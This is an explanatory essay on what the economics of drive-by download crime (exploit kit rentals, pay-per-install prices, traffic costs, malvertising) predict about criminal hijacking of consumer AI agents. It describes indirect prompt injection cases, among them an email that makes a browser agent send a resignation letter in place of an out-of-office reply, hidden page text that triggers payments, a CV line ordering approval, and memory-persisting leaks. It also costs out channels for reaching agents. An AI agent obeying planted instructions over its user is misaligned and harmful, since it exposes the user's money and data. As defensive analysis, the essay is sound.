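# What the economics of drive-by download attacks predict about criminal targeting of AI agents

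## What was a drive-by download, and what is its counterpart for AI agents?

A drive-by download infects a person's computer when their browser loads a malicious web page, without the person agreeing to install anything. Criminals used the method to take over computers in bulk between about 2006 and 2016. They bought or rented ready-made attack software, paid others to bring visitors to it, and made money from the computers they captured. Researchers collected the malicious pages, infiltrated parts of the trade, and measured its prices, success rates and earnings.

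The drive-by download may have a successor in attacks on consumer agents, AI systems that read pages or messages and act for a private person, for example by browsing, emailing or buying. These agents read a lot of text written by strangers. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that an AI system will read, so that the system follows them instead of its user. If the agent carries them out, it has been hijacked. Whether criminals will hijack agents on the scale of the drive-by trade depends largely on whether it is profitable, and records of that trade give some basis for an estimate.

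### One infection, from web page to malware

*Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) traced the whole chain. The researchers took about 77,000 malicious addresses from Google's Safe Browsing service, which lists dangerous pages, and added a second list compiled by volunteers. They then ran malware from both sources in a sealed test environment.

An infection began when someone visited a page that attackers had tampered with, usually on somebody else's website. Grier and colleagues checked a sample of these starting pages by hand and found legitimate websites that attackers had broken into. The page sent the visitor's browser through a series of redirections (automatic jumps from one address to the next), which obscured the final destination, a page hosting an exploit kit. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to take control of a program, and an exploit kit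 is a package of browser exploits sold or rented to customers who want to install malware. The kit checked the visitor's operating system, browser and plug-ins (add-on programs such as Adobe Flash and Java) for an old version with a flaw it could use. If it found one, it ran the matching exploit, then downloaded and started the payload, meaning whatever the attacker wants run after the break-in.

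Securelist's *Drive-by Downloads. The Web Under Siege*, a white paper from the security company Kaspersky, describes a 2007 attack through an ordinary website. In the weeks before the Super Bowl, attackers planted a short script on the website of Miami's Dolphin Stadium. The script silently connected visitors to another server, which tried to exploit two flaws in Microsoft software. Microsoft had already published security bulletins on both. On an unpatched Windows machine, the attack installed a program that gave the attackers full access.

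Attackers kept the exploit kit separate from the compromised sites because defenders kept shutting down or blocking the exploit pages. The attackers then kept pointing the same compromised sites at new exploit pages. Among the starting pages that Grier and colleagues studied, 99.8% led to an exploit on a different domain. The domains that hosted exploits stayed active for a median of 2.5 hours, compared with 44 days for the domains that sent visitors to them. The researchers estimated these lifetimes from address lookups, three quarters of which came from a single American internet provider.

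Most visits did not infect the visitor's computer. Screenshots from the control panel of Blackhole, the most popular kit of the time, showed a success rate of 9–14%. Grier and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal, and it comes from the criminals' own software, but it gives a rough idea of how often the attacks worked.

### One hijack, from request to action

Consumer agents reached a mass public in 2026. On 17 November Google made the task mode of its Gemini app free in six countries, for what it described as hundreds of millions of people. According to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*, the agent can sign into websites with stored passwords and, in the United States, pay with tokenised cards, which replace the real card number with a substitute. In September Meta had presented a rival, Muse, which Bell (2026), in *Meta reveals its AI agent*, described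 as an agent that acts on its own, "if you trust it to do that".

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example of how an attacker could turn such an agent against its user. Atlas is a browser with a built-in agent, and OpenAI had trained a second AI system to search for ways to mislead that agent. In the attack this system found, the attacker sends the user an email that instructs the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, treats it as authoritative, and sends the resignation instead of writing the reply.

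OpenAI mentions forwarded tax documents and money transfers as possible results, which would be more profitable for a criminal than a resignation letter. The attacker's instructions could also be in a web page instead of an email. *Fooling AI Agents*, a 2026 analysis by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the same sequence for websites. The attacker hides text in a page, a user gives an agent a routine task, and the agent loads the page and performs the attacker's task instead. Unit 42 has already found pages that attempt this, including some that try to trigger payments.

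The attacker in these cases never needs the user's password. According to Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Gemini's agent in Chrome can open the same sites as its user, including those where the user is signed in. The kit behind a drive-by download installed malware without asking the victim anything, but an agent's user may get a chance to stop the attack. Google's agent may hand over to the user to finalise a payment, and it aims to ask for confirmation before it sends a message or submits a form. Google adds that these safeguards do not guarantee protection.

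### Data and instructions in a language model

These attacks exploit the way a large language model, the core of an agent, handles text. The model continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of the email or web page all enter the model as one long prompt, from which it computes what is likely to come next. People can see that the first two parts are orders and the third is material to work on. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that inside the model there is no such distinction, only the "next token".

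His example is a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate adds a hidden line to their CV telling the model to approve the application. If the model complies, it has treated data as an instruction.

Older software had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a website and the database runs them. Developers stopped this with parameterised queries, which send the visitor's input separately from the command so that the database never executes it. A prompt has no equivalent separation between instructions and data. Developers can mark the page's text as data, train the model to give priority to genuine instructions, or screen incoming text for suspicious passages. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks one. These measures lower the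 odds of a hijack, but he thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever reduce them to zero.

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection within months of ChatGPT's release and tested it on real systems. Microsoft's Edge browser then had a sidebar chatbot that could read the open page, and the researchers found that text on the page could steer the chatbot even when the user could not see that text. This comes close to a drive-by download, because opening the page with the sidebar switched on was enough to expose the model. The researchers also pointed out that prompt injection takes less technical skill and less money than other attacks on machine-learning systems, which could give criminals an economic reason to use it.

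### The two chains compared

| Stage | Drive-by download | Hijack of a consumer agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding victims | Attackers break into legitimate websites or buy visits, and redirect browsers to the exploit page | Attackers place text where agents will read it, such as web pages, emails, calendar invitations and shared documents |
| Breaking in | An exploit uses a flaw in the browser or a plug-in | The planted text leads the model to treat it as an instruction |
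| Delivering the payload | The kit downloads malware and runs it on the computer | The payload is an instruction, and usually arrives in the same text |
| Earning money | Theft of bank logins, spam, faked clicks on adverts, sale of useless antivirus programs, resale of the computer | Possible routes include money transfers, purchases and the theft of private documents |
| Avoiding detection | Redirections obscure the exploit page, and attackers replace its domain within hours | The text is invisible to people, or looks like ordinary correspondence |

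The stages match well enough for a comparison, but the break-in works differently. A browser exploit relies on a specific flaw in specific versions of a program, and it stops working on a computer once the maker has released a patch and the owner has installed it. Drive-by attackers depended on the delay between the patch's release and its installation. According to Securelist, nearly all the exploits in circulation in 2008 targeted flaws that already had a patch. Securelist also cites an estimate that about a third of installed desktop applications had a known flaw for which a patch was available.

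Prompt injection doesn't depend on a single bug that a patch could remove. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) compares the most effective attacks to social engineering, which is manipulating people with a plausible story. Most attempts OpenAI knows of fail because the model refuses, but one attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked in half of the tests when the user made a particular request.

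OpenAI's 50% and Blackhole's 9–14% measure different things, so they don't show that agents are the easier target. Blackhole's figure is a share of a mixed group of visitors, many of whom had nothing on their computers that the kit could exploit. OpenAI's comes from repeated trials of one carefully written attack under a request that suited it. Success is also less predictable with agents: a browser with the right patch resists the same exploit on every visit, whereas an agent that ignores a planted instruction today may follow it tomorrow. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes the outcome of prompt injection as non-deterministic, unlike that of SQL injection. This favours an attacker who can easily keep trying. However, the company that runs an agent can update the model for everyone at once, as OpenAI did for all Atlas users after finding the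 resignation attack, without waiting for millions of owners to install anything.

The attacks also differ in how long the attacker keeps control. Until somebody cleans an infected computer, the attacker can steal passwords from it, send spam through it or sell access to other criminals. Control of a hijacked agent may end when the agent finishes the task during which it read the planted text. In that case, the attacker must decide in advance what the agent should do and has only one chance to profit.

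Some hijacks do last, because many assistants keep a memory of earlier conversations, and an attacker who gets an instruction into that memory can influence later sessions. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) lists the SpAIware case, in which a website or document caused an assistant to store the attacker's instructions and then continuously leak the user's data. Brodt and colleagues treat this kind of persistence as a regular stage of the more developed attacks. The economics depend heavily on how common it becomes, because a lasting hijack can earn money more than once, as an infected computer did.

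### Why the economics carry over

Criminals who used drive-by downloads attacked whoever happened to visit, accepted that most attempts would fail, and relied on a large number of visits to make money. Indirect prompt injection lends itself to the same approach because, as Brodt and colleagues put it, "a single poisoned resource can compromise every user whose application retrieves it". Like a drive-by operator, a criminal who attacks agents for money therefore has to consider what it costs to reach a victim, how often the attack works, and how much each success brings in. Spies and pranksters also plant instructions for AI systems, but price data will be of little use in predicting what they do.

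Drive-by downloads also show that criminals will tolerate a low success rate. The leading exploit kit in 2012 failed on roughly nine visits in ten, yet exploit kits and other drive-by attacks were then spreading at least 32 families of malware. So the failure of most injections against a well-defended agent is weak evidence that criminals won't try them. The failure rate has to be weighed against the cost of another attempt. For drive-by downloads, we can work out that cost because breaking into computers and exploiting them afterwards were often done by different criminals, who sold their services to one another at prices that are on record.

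## Who did what in the drive-by trade, and what did each service cost?

Five kinds of business made up the drive-by trade:

- Kit authors wrote the exploits, packaged them, and sold or rented out the package.
- Traffic sellers delivered visitors to malicious pages, at a price per thousand visits.
- Pay-per-install services installed a customer's program on other people's computers for a fixed price per machine.
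- Affiliates were subcontractors whom these services paid for each infection or visit they supplied.
- Customers provided the malware and kept whatever it earned.

Many people did more than one of these jobs. Someone who ran a botnet, a network of infected computers, could also work as an affiliate and let a pay-per-install service put other people's malware on those computers. A customer with some technical skill could bypass the service by renting a kit, buying visitors and infecting their computers directly.

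### Buying infected computers by the thousand

*Measuring Pay-per-Install* (Caballero, Grier and colleagues, 2011) describes how an order to a pay-per-install service worked. The customer paid the service to install a program and chose the countries where it would be installed. The service supplied each affiliate with a small program called a downloader, which carried that affiliate's identification number. Affiliates got the downloader onto as many computers as they could, through drive-by downloads, by bundling it with harmless software on file-sharing networks, or by tricking people into running it. Once on a computer, the downloader fetched the customers' programs, ran them and sent the affiliate's number back to the service. Affiliates earned nothing for failed attempts, and customers didn't need to know how the infection had happened.

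The researchers infiltrated four of these services, LoaderAdv, GoldInstall, Virut and Zlob, between August 2010 and February 2011. They wrote programs that imitated each service's downloader and requested the customers' malware, but never reported an installation, so that no affiliate would get paid. For three of the services, they sent the requests through Tor, an anonymity network, to make them appear to come from 15 countries. They collected 1,060,895 programs, of which only 9,153 were different files, because their programs made requests so often that they usually received a file they already had.

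Caballero and colleagues compared their August collection with the security company FireEye's list of the 20 most common malware families to see how much of the world's malware passed through these services. They found 12 of the 20. Three others were probably generic labels rather than real families, and the remaining five never turned up. The researchers did not infiltrate every pay-per-install service, so 12 is a minimum. Five of the 12 were themselves programs for downloading malware or selling installs, so some of the buyers were middlemen.

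A thousand installs cost $100 to $180 in the United States and Britain, or 10 to 18 cents per computer. The price was $20 to $160 in other European countries and $7 to $8 in the least popular regions, mostly in Asia. These are asking prices from the websites of three install sellers, and nobody has published a record of what customers paid.

The differences between countries partly reflect what customers could do with the computers. A spam program needed little more than a unique internet address, and one such program, Rustock, went to every country alike. Sellers of fake antivirus software concentrated on Europe and the United States because they needed victims who could read the warnings and had a suitable way to pay.

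For this price, customers shared each computer with other customers. When the researchers ran one LoaderAdv downloader under supervision, it fetched programs for sending spam and stealing passwords, along with a rival service's downloaders, in less than ten minutes. LoaderAdv could charge several customers for the same computer while paying the affiliate once. But the more programs it installed, the more likely the owner was to notice and clean the machine, which made every customer's purchase less valuable.

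This overselling may explain why some affiliates bought installs as well as selling them. A service that sells each computer several times can charge each customer less than it pays the affiliate, and an affiliate can profit from the difference. One LoaderAdv affiliate was a GoldInstall customer for four days, using it to spread the affiliate's own LoaderAdv downloader. Caballero and colleagues suspect that LoaderAdv was paying more for an install in certain countries than GoldInstall charged. A few affiliates bought installs from the same service they sold to. The researchers identified these affiliates by the numbers in their downloaders but did not see any payments, so the motive is a guess.

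The price of an install did not cover keeping the malware undetected, so customers also had to arrange that. Antivirus programs recognise many malicious files by their signatures, which work like fingerprints. Customers used packers, tools that change a file's signature without changing what the program does, and usually bought them from another supplier. They repacked a malware family every 11 days on average, and every 6.5 days for the ten families the researchers collected most often. One seller of fake antivirus software repacked its malware more than twice a day. Zlob automatically repacked the downloaders it gave its affiliates. When the researchers requested the same downloader 27 times, they received 27 different files.

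In a more respectable form of pay-per-install, companies paid to have their programs bundled with more popular software. *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software* reports that the main buyers were makers of unwanted software, such as programs that inserted adverts into web pages or changed browser settings.

### Renting a kit and buying visitors

A customer who rented a kit had to find visitors for it. Grier and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the pay-per-install study, studied this side of the trade in 2012. They identified the kit behind each of their 77,000 malicious addresses from patterns in the addresses, which stayed the same when the domain changed because every customer of a kit ran the same software.

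Blackhole accounted for 29% of the malicious addresses, more than twice the share of its nearest competitor, Incognito. That figure probably understates Blackhole's share, because almost half of the starting domains led straight to a malware file, with no sign of which kit, if any, had been used. Blackhole accounted for more than half of the domains that the researchers could match to a kit.

Kit authors charged in two ways, by licence and by rental. Buyers of Phoenix, an older kit, paid once for a licence that covered a single domain. The licence cost $400 in November 2009, and new versions started at $2,200 about two years later. Buyers had to find a server and keep it running themselves. Blackhole's author also rented out servers with the kit already installed, and handled domain registration, updates and support.

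Rental prices ranged from $50 for an hour to $500 for a month. Grier and colleagues call this range surprisingly narrow and have no explanation for it. At the hourly price, a month would cost about $36,000, so either almost nobody rented by the hour or one of the figures is wrong. The monthly price is the better estimate of costs for a business that ran continuously.

Visitors were cheap. A service called SellMeYourTraffic offered its affiliates $0.80 to $3.00 per thousand visits and accepted visitors of any quality. Traffbiz, a Russian competitor, paid $1.60 per thousand for visitors from Russia. Both services sent their visitors to Blackhole. Grier and colleagues call such businesses Traffic-PPI services, because they bought visits, ran them through a kit and sold the resulting installs to customers, who had to provide only the malware.

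### What it cost to produce an install

These prices make it possible to estimate the cost of infecting a computer. If a thousand visits cost a certain amount and only some of the visitors become infected, the traffic for a thousand installs costs

price of a thousand visits ÷ success rate.

The only available success rate is Blackhole's 9–14%, which comes from screenshots of the kit's control panel. The table combines this rate with SellMeYourTraffic's traffic prices and the American and British install prices to show the best and worst cases these figures allow for the criminal.

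| | Most favourable | Least favourable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price of a thousand visits | $0.80 | $3.00 |
| Success rate | 14% | 9% |
| Visits needed for a thousand installs | 7,100 | 11,100 |
| Traffic cost of a thousand installs | $6 | $33 |
| Sale price of a thousand installs | $180 | $100 |
| Left over before kit rental | $174 | $67 |
| Installs needed to cover a month's rental at $500 | 2,900 | 7,500 |

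Even in the least favourable case, traffic costs only a third of the sale price. The kit's rental matters more to a small operation than to a large one. Someone who bought 100,000 visits a month would infect 9,000 to 14,000 computers, and the rental would add $36 to $56 to the cost of each thousand infections. With a million visits a month, it would add about $4 to $6. An operator who could find enough visitors therefore had a strong reason to expand.

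The margins in the table are probably too high. The prices come from different sellers and years. The install prices date from 2011, and the traffic and rental prices come from a 2012 study. The install price is also what the customer paid the service, which had to pay its affiliates out of it. But a service that sold the same computer to several customers collected that price more than once.

The biggest problem is geography. SellMeYourTraffic bought visits of any kind, and many of them may have come from countries where an install was worth very little. American visitors may well have cost more than $3.00 per thousand. Turning the calculation round gives the most that an operator could pay for a thousand visits without making a loss, again leaving out the kit:

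success rate × price of a thousand installs.

For American and British visitors this comes to between $9 and $25. In the cheapest regions it is $0.63 to $1.12, near or below the bottom of SellMeYourTraffic's range. The same kit with the same success rate could make good money in one country and lose money in another. At Traffbiz's price of $1.60 per thousand visits, the traffic for a thousand Russian installs cost $11 to $18. Selling those installs at $20, the lowest European price, would have left a small profit, but selling them at the under-$10 price that applied outside Europe and the United States would have left a loss.

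The same calculation works for AI agents if exposures to a planted instruction replace visits and hijacks replace installs. Criminals can also compare hijacking agents with paying for malware installs. In 2011, someone with working malware could pay less than 20 cents to have it installed on an American computer.

### How specialisation lowered the skill required

A gang that did everything itself had to write exploits, break into websites, run servers, write malware, hide it from antivirus programs and turn the results into cash. Few people can do all of these well. Each product on the market removed some of the work. Someone who bought a Phoenix licence no longer had to write exploits but still had to manage a server. Someone who rented Blackhole didn't have to manage a server either, but still had to find visitors and malware. Someone who bought installs needed only the malware.

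The malware was also for sale. Several of the families that Caballero and colleagues collected, including the password stealers Zbot and SpyEye, were toolkits that a buyer could adapt without writing a new program. Someone with a few hundred dollars who didn't know how to break into a computer could in principle buy a toolkit and a packer, repack the malware the toolkit produced, and order a thousand installs.

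Specialisation also let many people use one skilled person's work. When Blackhole's author added a new exploit to the rented servers, every renter could use it. Grier and colleagues found that 77% of the exploit domains that used a kit delivered only one malware family, while Blackhole as a whole delivered a wide variety, as one would expect if many customers were each using the kit to spread their own malware. By contrast, 92% of the domains leading to Incognito delivered SpyEye, which surprised the researchers because anyone could buy the kit. One group may have been responsible for most of Incognito's use, but SpyEye was also on general sale, so the domains could have belonged to many people.

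Renting an exploit kit cost much less than buying the same number of exploits separately. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) examined offers made between July 2010 and April 2017 on a Russian criminal forum that Allodi had joined, which the study calls RuMarket to conceal its identity. A single exploit had a median price of about $2,000, and the most expensive cost $8,000. The median exploit kit contained seven exploits and rented for $400, for a period that Allodi takes to be about three weeks. Seven exploits bought separately at the median price would have cost $14,000. This comparison somewhat overstates the saving, because the kits' exploits were older when they first appeared on the market, and exploits lose value with age. But renters paid for only a few weeks' use, and a kit's author could collect rent from many customers for the same work.

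Kit rentals also became cheaper during those years, and Allodi thinks low prices may have brought in "wannabe-criminals" and produced more attacks. The evidence for this decline comes from only five kits, after Allodi excluded one suspiciously cheap offer. The evidence that price affects how widely criminals use an exploit is better. Allodi checked 78 of the exploits on offer against the security company Symantec's records of large-scale attacks. Exploits in more expensive packages were less likely to appear in those records. This correlation comes from a small sample from one forum, but it supports the idea that mass attackers respond to costs.

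### How far crime became a commodity

If anyone could buy all the components of a crime, the number of criminals would depend almost entirely on the profits. Caballero and colleagues subtitled their study "The Commoditization of Malware Distribution", and some of their findings fit that description. Sellers quoted prices per thousand installs, by country. Of the 20 malware families the researchers collected most often, seven came through more than one service, so customers were willing to switch. Affiliates could resell installs from one service to another, which is possible only if the buyer doesn't much care where an install comes from.

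van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018), in *Plug and Prey?*, tested the idea on a much larger scale. In their definition, a commodity is something that a buyer can get equally well from one seller or another, in a single purchase between strangers. They reasoned that such goods should turn up on anonymous online markets, where buyers and sellers never learn each other's identity. So they examined eight of these markets, from the original Silk Road to AlphaBay, between 2011 and 2017. They used a classifier to sort about 44,000 listings by the part each could play in a criminal business, and estimated sales from customers' reviews.

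Almost every component was available, but the trade was small. Sales between criminals came to at least $8 million over the whole period. More than 90% of that was for what the researchers call cash-out, mainly stolen card details and other ways of turning crime into money. Exploits brought in less than $18,000 in six years, at a median price of about $5. Most were ordinary attacks on Microsoft Office documents and browsers. Malware brought in less than $58,000. No listings in the researchers' sample offered ready-made customer support for fraud, or the code that criminals insert into a bank's web page to steal from its customers.

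van Wegberg and colleagues set these sums against the FBI's figure of over $1 billion for ransomware in 2016. If a beginner could really build a ransomware business from parts bought on these markets, the profits should have attracted many beginners, and sales of the parts should have grown much faster. They conclude that important parts are still hard to buy and that commoditisation is "a spottier phenomenon than was previously assumed".

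This result applies only partly to drive-by downloads. The researchers note that subscriptions, affiliate programmes and offers in languages other than English are a poor fit for the markets they studied. Blackhole was a rental, the pay-per-install services ran on affiliates, and the forum where Allodi found several of the leading kits was Russian. The low sales of exploits on AlphaBay are therefore weak evidence of how many people rented Blackhole, but they do suggest that criminals could not easily sell exploits in one-off deals with strangers.

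The reason is probably that a kit or an install service requires a continuing relationship. A kit loses value unless its author keeps updating it, and a customer who has ordered a thousand installs has to trust the seller's count. RuMarket's administrators enforced rules against cheating by sellers, and most sellers used an escrow service, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until delivery. The administrators also checked newcomers, and Allodi needed about six months and some knowledge of Russian to build a credible identity on related forums before they granted access. Buyers who got in still had limited choice, since Allodi counted 22 sellers of identifiable exploits in seven years and only six exploit kits.

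Reputation continued to matter on more open markets. Van Wegberg, Miedema and colleagues note in *Go See a Specialist?* that one listing may sell very well while an identical one does not. Pavlovskaia and Belousov (2024) report in *Dark Deals* that the price of an exploit depends on the seller's reputation, how many buyers the seller will supply, and whether anyone else offers it. These factors would not affect the price of a true commodity.

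Specialisation thus lowered the technical skill a criminal needed, but an outsider still had to find the right people and win their trust. These barriers may help explain the wide margins calculated above. In a market that anyone could enter, competitors would have undercut a seller who spent $6 to $33 on traffic and charged $100 or more. Either the real costs were higher than the records suggest, or too few people could compete.

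Allodi observes that sellers must describe an exploit in enough detail to attract buyers, but not so much that buyers can reproduce it without paying. The problem should be worse for prompt injection, because the whole attack may be a few paragraphs of text that a customer can copy and resell. Blackhole's author avoided part of this problem by renting out a running server instead of handing over the software. Sellers of attacks on AI agents would have a similar reason to keep the text to themselves and charge for each successful hijack.

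## How did attackers bring victims to malicious pages, and how could they reach agents?

Anyone who rented an exploit kit also had to find visitors, and in a large operation the visitors cost more than the kit. Visitors came mainly from legitimate websites that attackers had broken into and from malvertising, which means buying or abusing advertising space to deliver an attack.

### Compromised websites

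An attacker who broke into a website could use its audience until somebody repaired the site, but that audience was usually tiny. Grier and colleagues estimated it from address lookups, which browsers make to find a site's server. The median compromised site in their data had 30 lookups a day, but the top 1% each had more than 22,548, about a quarter of google.com's count. In a typical group of 100 compromised sites, the busiest would have had at least 15 times as many lookups as the 50 quietest combined. These figures are better for ranking sites than for counting victims, because some lookups came from people visiting harmless pages on the same site.

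Attackers without a popular site had to gather visitors from many small ones. *All Your iFRAMEs Point to Us* (Provos, Mavrommatis and colleagues, 2008) describes networks in which more than 21,000 websites sent visitors to a single malware server. Many of these websites were poorly maintained. Of the compromised sites that ran Apache, a common web-server program, 38% reported an outdated version with known flaws.

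For the same study, researchers picked out suspicious pages from Google's copy of the web between January and October 2007 and opened them in an unpatched version of Internet Explorer. They found 3.4 million malicious addresses on about 180,000 sites, and about 1.3% of Google searches returned at least one of them. The searcher still had to click on a malicious link. If each of those results pages listed ten links and one was malicious, a random click would have reached it in about one of every 770 Google searches.

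### Malvertising

A website that sells advertising space usually doesn't choose the ads. Its pages include code from an ad network, a company that matches advertisers with websites, and this code requests an ad on each visit. The network may supply an ad from one of its advertisers or resell the space to another network, which may resell it again. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2012) point out in *Knowing Your Enemy* that a malicious network at the end of this chain could deliver its ad straight to the visitor's browser, without submitting it to the more reputable networks earlier in the chain. A website could therefore deal only with a reputable network and still show an ad that this network had never seen.

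Provos and colleagues traced one such chain from the website of a Dutch radio station. The station showed a banner from a German advertising site, whose code redirected the browser to an American advertiser, then to two addresses in the Netherlands, and finally to an exploit site in Austria. They doubt that the first companies in the chain knew about the malware. Ads accounted for 2% of the infected sites in their study, but 12% when the sites were weighted by how often they appeared in search results. Ads gave attackers access to popular websites that were too well protected to break into.

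Starting in June 2011, Li and colleagues sent an automated browser to the home pages of the 90,000 most popular websites every three days. Of these pages, 53,100 carried ads. By the end of October, the researchers had found malicious ad chains on 617 of the pages with ads. They could not confirm about a tenth of these cases, but the rest still amount to just over 1% of the pages with ads. Among the chains that existing security scanners also caught, 64% passed through more than one ad network. Google's DoubleClick was part of 101 chains but connected directly to a malicious party in only eight.

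In *The Dark Alleys of Madison Avenue*, Zarras, Kapravelos and colleagues (2014) collected 673,596 different ads over three months and checked them with an exploit detector, 49 blocklists and a service that runs files through 51 antivirus products. About 1% of the ads were malicious. Almost three quarters of the detections came from blocklists, so the figure covers scams and other abuse as well as drive-by downloads. It may also be somewhat high, because some of the ads came from websites with a record of malicious behaviour.

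Zarras and colleagues found that vetting had failed at some ad networks, where more than a third of all ads were malicious. The space for a malicious ad went through up to 30 auctions, compared with up to 15 for a harmless one. In the longest chains of auctions, the last sales typically took place among networks that the researchers had already caught serving malicious ads. The researchers suggest that these smaller networks got the space only when larger ones had failed to buy it.

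Attackers seem to have cared more about the size of a website's audience than the kind of website. The 10,000 most popular sites showed 82% of the malicious ads, but also 77% of all ads. When Yahoo's website carried malicious ads for several days around New Year 2014, they likely caused 27,000 infections an hour, assuming that 9% of about 300,000 hourly exposures led to infection.

Malicious ads are still common, although most no longer rely on browser exploits. Confiant's *Malvertising & Ad Quality Index* (2026) covers more than a trillion ad impressions (single showings of an ad) in 2025, of which one in 133 was dangerous or highly disruptive. MediaPost's *Malicious Ads Through In-App Networks On The Rise* reports that the security company GeoEdge studied 25 billion mobile app ads and blocked 185 million as unsafe, or one in 135. Both companies sell protection against bad ads and decide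 for themselves what counts as one, so the close match may be a coincidence. But Confiant's method has an advantage over the academic studies because it checks ads as they appear to real visitors, according to its *MAQ Index H1 2025* (2025), whereas an attacker could recognise a researcher's automated browser and show it something harmless.

Websites also still have limited control over the ads they carry. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026) cites this as one reason problematic advertorials (ads written to look like articles) appear on prominent news sites such as CNN and the Guardian.

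Documents from Meta give a rough price for reaching people this way. According to the Reuters reporter Horwitz, the company estimated in late 2024 that it showed 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them. That is about $1.28 per thousand impressions. This is within the range SellMeYourTraffic paid in 2012, but SellMeYourTraffic was paying for visits to the attacker's page, while an impression only puts an ad on someone's screen.

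### Six ways to reach an agent

Many of the readers an attacker reaches will be people, who are useless to the attacker unless the page also contains a scam aimed at them. An attacker who pays for every reader therefore pays, for a thousand agents,

price of a thousand readers ÷ share of readers that are agents.

At Meta's $1.28 per thousand readers, reaching a thousand agents would cost $128 if one reader in a hundred were an agent, and about $13 if one in ten were. These shares are only illustrations, but they show that an attacker who pays per reader spends more to reach each agent when fewer readers are agents. Posting a comment, by contrast, costs the same however many people ignore it.

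| Channel | What the attacker pays for | Can the attacker select agents? | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search results | A page and its ranking | Only by choosing the topic | The search company's ranking and removals |
| Advertisements | Every impression or click | Poorly | Ad review, and agents that skip ads |
| Comments and reviews | An account and a little time | Only by choosing the page | Moderators, who can read the text |
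| Email | Sending messages | Only by choosing the addresses | Spam filters |
| Calendar invitations | Sending invitations | Only by choosing the addresses | Rules on whose invitations appear |
| Add-ons | Development and promotion | Yes, only agent users install them | Review by the add-on store, and the user's caution |

Attackers already manipulate search rankings to bring agents to their pages, and *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two such campaigns. One used a page that posed as documentation for programmers, a good way to attract coding agents. The page also tried to cheat human developers, so the attacker could spread its cost over both kinds of victim. The other campaign imitated a cryptocurrency service. When the security company Zscaler tested 26 models on it, two classified the fake site as legitimate, but none did when they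 could compare it with the real site. A search engine that lists the real site next to the imitation would therefore make the attack harder.

Advertising looks like a poor way to reach agents, at least while most readers are human. Drive-by attackers could sort their visitors. Traffbiz, for example, sent Russians to the exploit kit and showed everyone else an ordinary banner. Segura and Boyd (2016), in *Uncovering the secrets of malvertising*, considered this combination of mass reach and precise targeting the main attraction of malicious ads. But ad networks profile people, and an agent working in its user's browser may look just like the user. Ad companies also try to filter out automated visits, because advertisers don't want to pay for them. Finally, ads usually sit in a separate frame, which an agent could skip without missing anything its user had asked for. Even so, according to Proofpoint's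 *Notes from Underground*, some criminals plan to put instructions for agents in parts of an ad that people don't see.

Such an ad would also have to pass review, but platforms differ widely in how strict their review is, so an attacker would look for the weakest. Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads in 2025, more than 99% of them before anyone saw them, according to its *2025 Ads Safety Report*. That percentage covers only the ads Google caught, for offences ranging from trademark misuse to scams, so it doesn't show how many Google missed. Google's *Prevent malware in ad content* sets a minimum suspension of three months for certain buyers whose ads contain malware. Meta was more lenient, according to Fortune (2025), banning advertisers only when it was 95% certain of fraud and charging some of the remaining suspects higher fees. Confiant found that the highest rate of security violations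 among 13 large ad platforms was 300 times the lowest, although all 13 faced the same threats.

Using AI to review ads adds another weakness. Google now relies on its Gemini models to detect bad ads, and PPC Land reports that by the end of 2025 Google reviewed most new ads in one common search format instantly. Instant review can stop an ad before it runs. But according to Proofpoint, Unit 42 found a scam page with hidden text meant to persuade AI reviewers to approve it.

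Attackers could put prompt injections in comments and reviews, much as they could use user posts for drive-by attacks. Provos and colleagues describe forums and blogs that let users post web code, so an attacker could add a link to an exploit without breaking into the site. A site could prevent this by accepting only plain text. That rule is much less useful against prompt injection, because the attacker needs only plain text. It does make the instruction harder to hide from people, so moderators and other readers may notice it. If they don't, the attacker benefits from the audience and reputation that someone else built for the page. Blocklists help little, since few companies would block a popular shopping site because of one review.

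Email reaches agents through the user's own account. The attacker can't tell which recipients have an agent that reads their mail, but wasted messages cost very little. Proofpoint found tools for producing such attacks on sale from about $150 a month. At that price, an attacker who sends 100,000 emails a month pays $1.50 per thousand, plus the cost of sending them. Spam filters can catch bulk mail from a suspicious sender whatever the text says, but filters that look for malicious code may not be enough. Proofpoint examined a PDF that looked like an ordinary confidentiality agreement but contained instructions for an agent, and none of the antivirus products that scanned it flagged it.

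Criminals have already used calendar invitations to steal passwords, but the recipient had to open the invitation and follow a link. An agent that summarises the user's day may read the invitation's text without any action from the user. In Proofpoint's example, the invitation appeared in the victim's calendar even though the victim had not accepted it. It could also stay there until the date of the meeting, so the agent could read it several times, whereas newer messages soon push an email down the inbox. A calendar that shows only invitations from known contacts would block most of these attempts.

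Add-ons, which connect an agent to other services or give it new abilities, are the most selective route, since nobody without an agent has a reason to install one. They also take the most work to prepare. The attacker has to make something people want, get it past any store review, and persuade users to install it. In 2025, Confiant documented ads that offered malware disguised as two real AI products, OpenAI's Sora and the design program Krea. Those ads aimed to infect people's computers, but similar ones could promote a malicious add-on. Because users have to agree to the installation, this route resembles the trade in bundled unwanted software more than a drive-by download.

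### Are agents cheaper or harder to reach than people?

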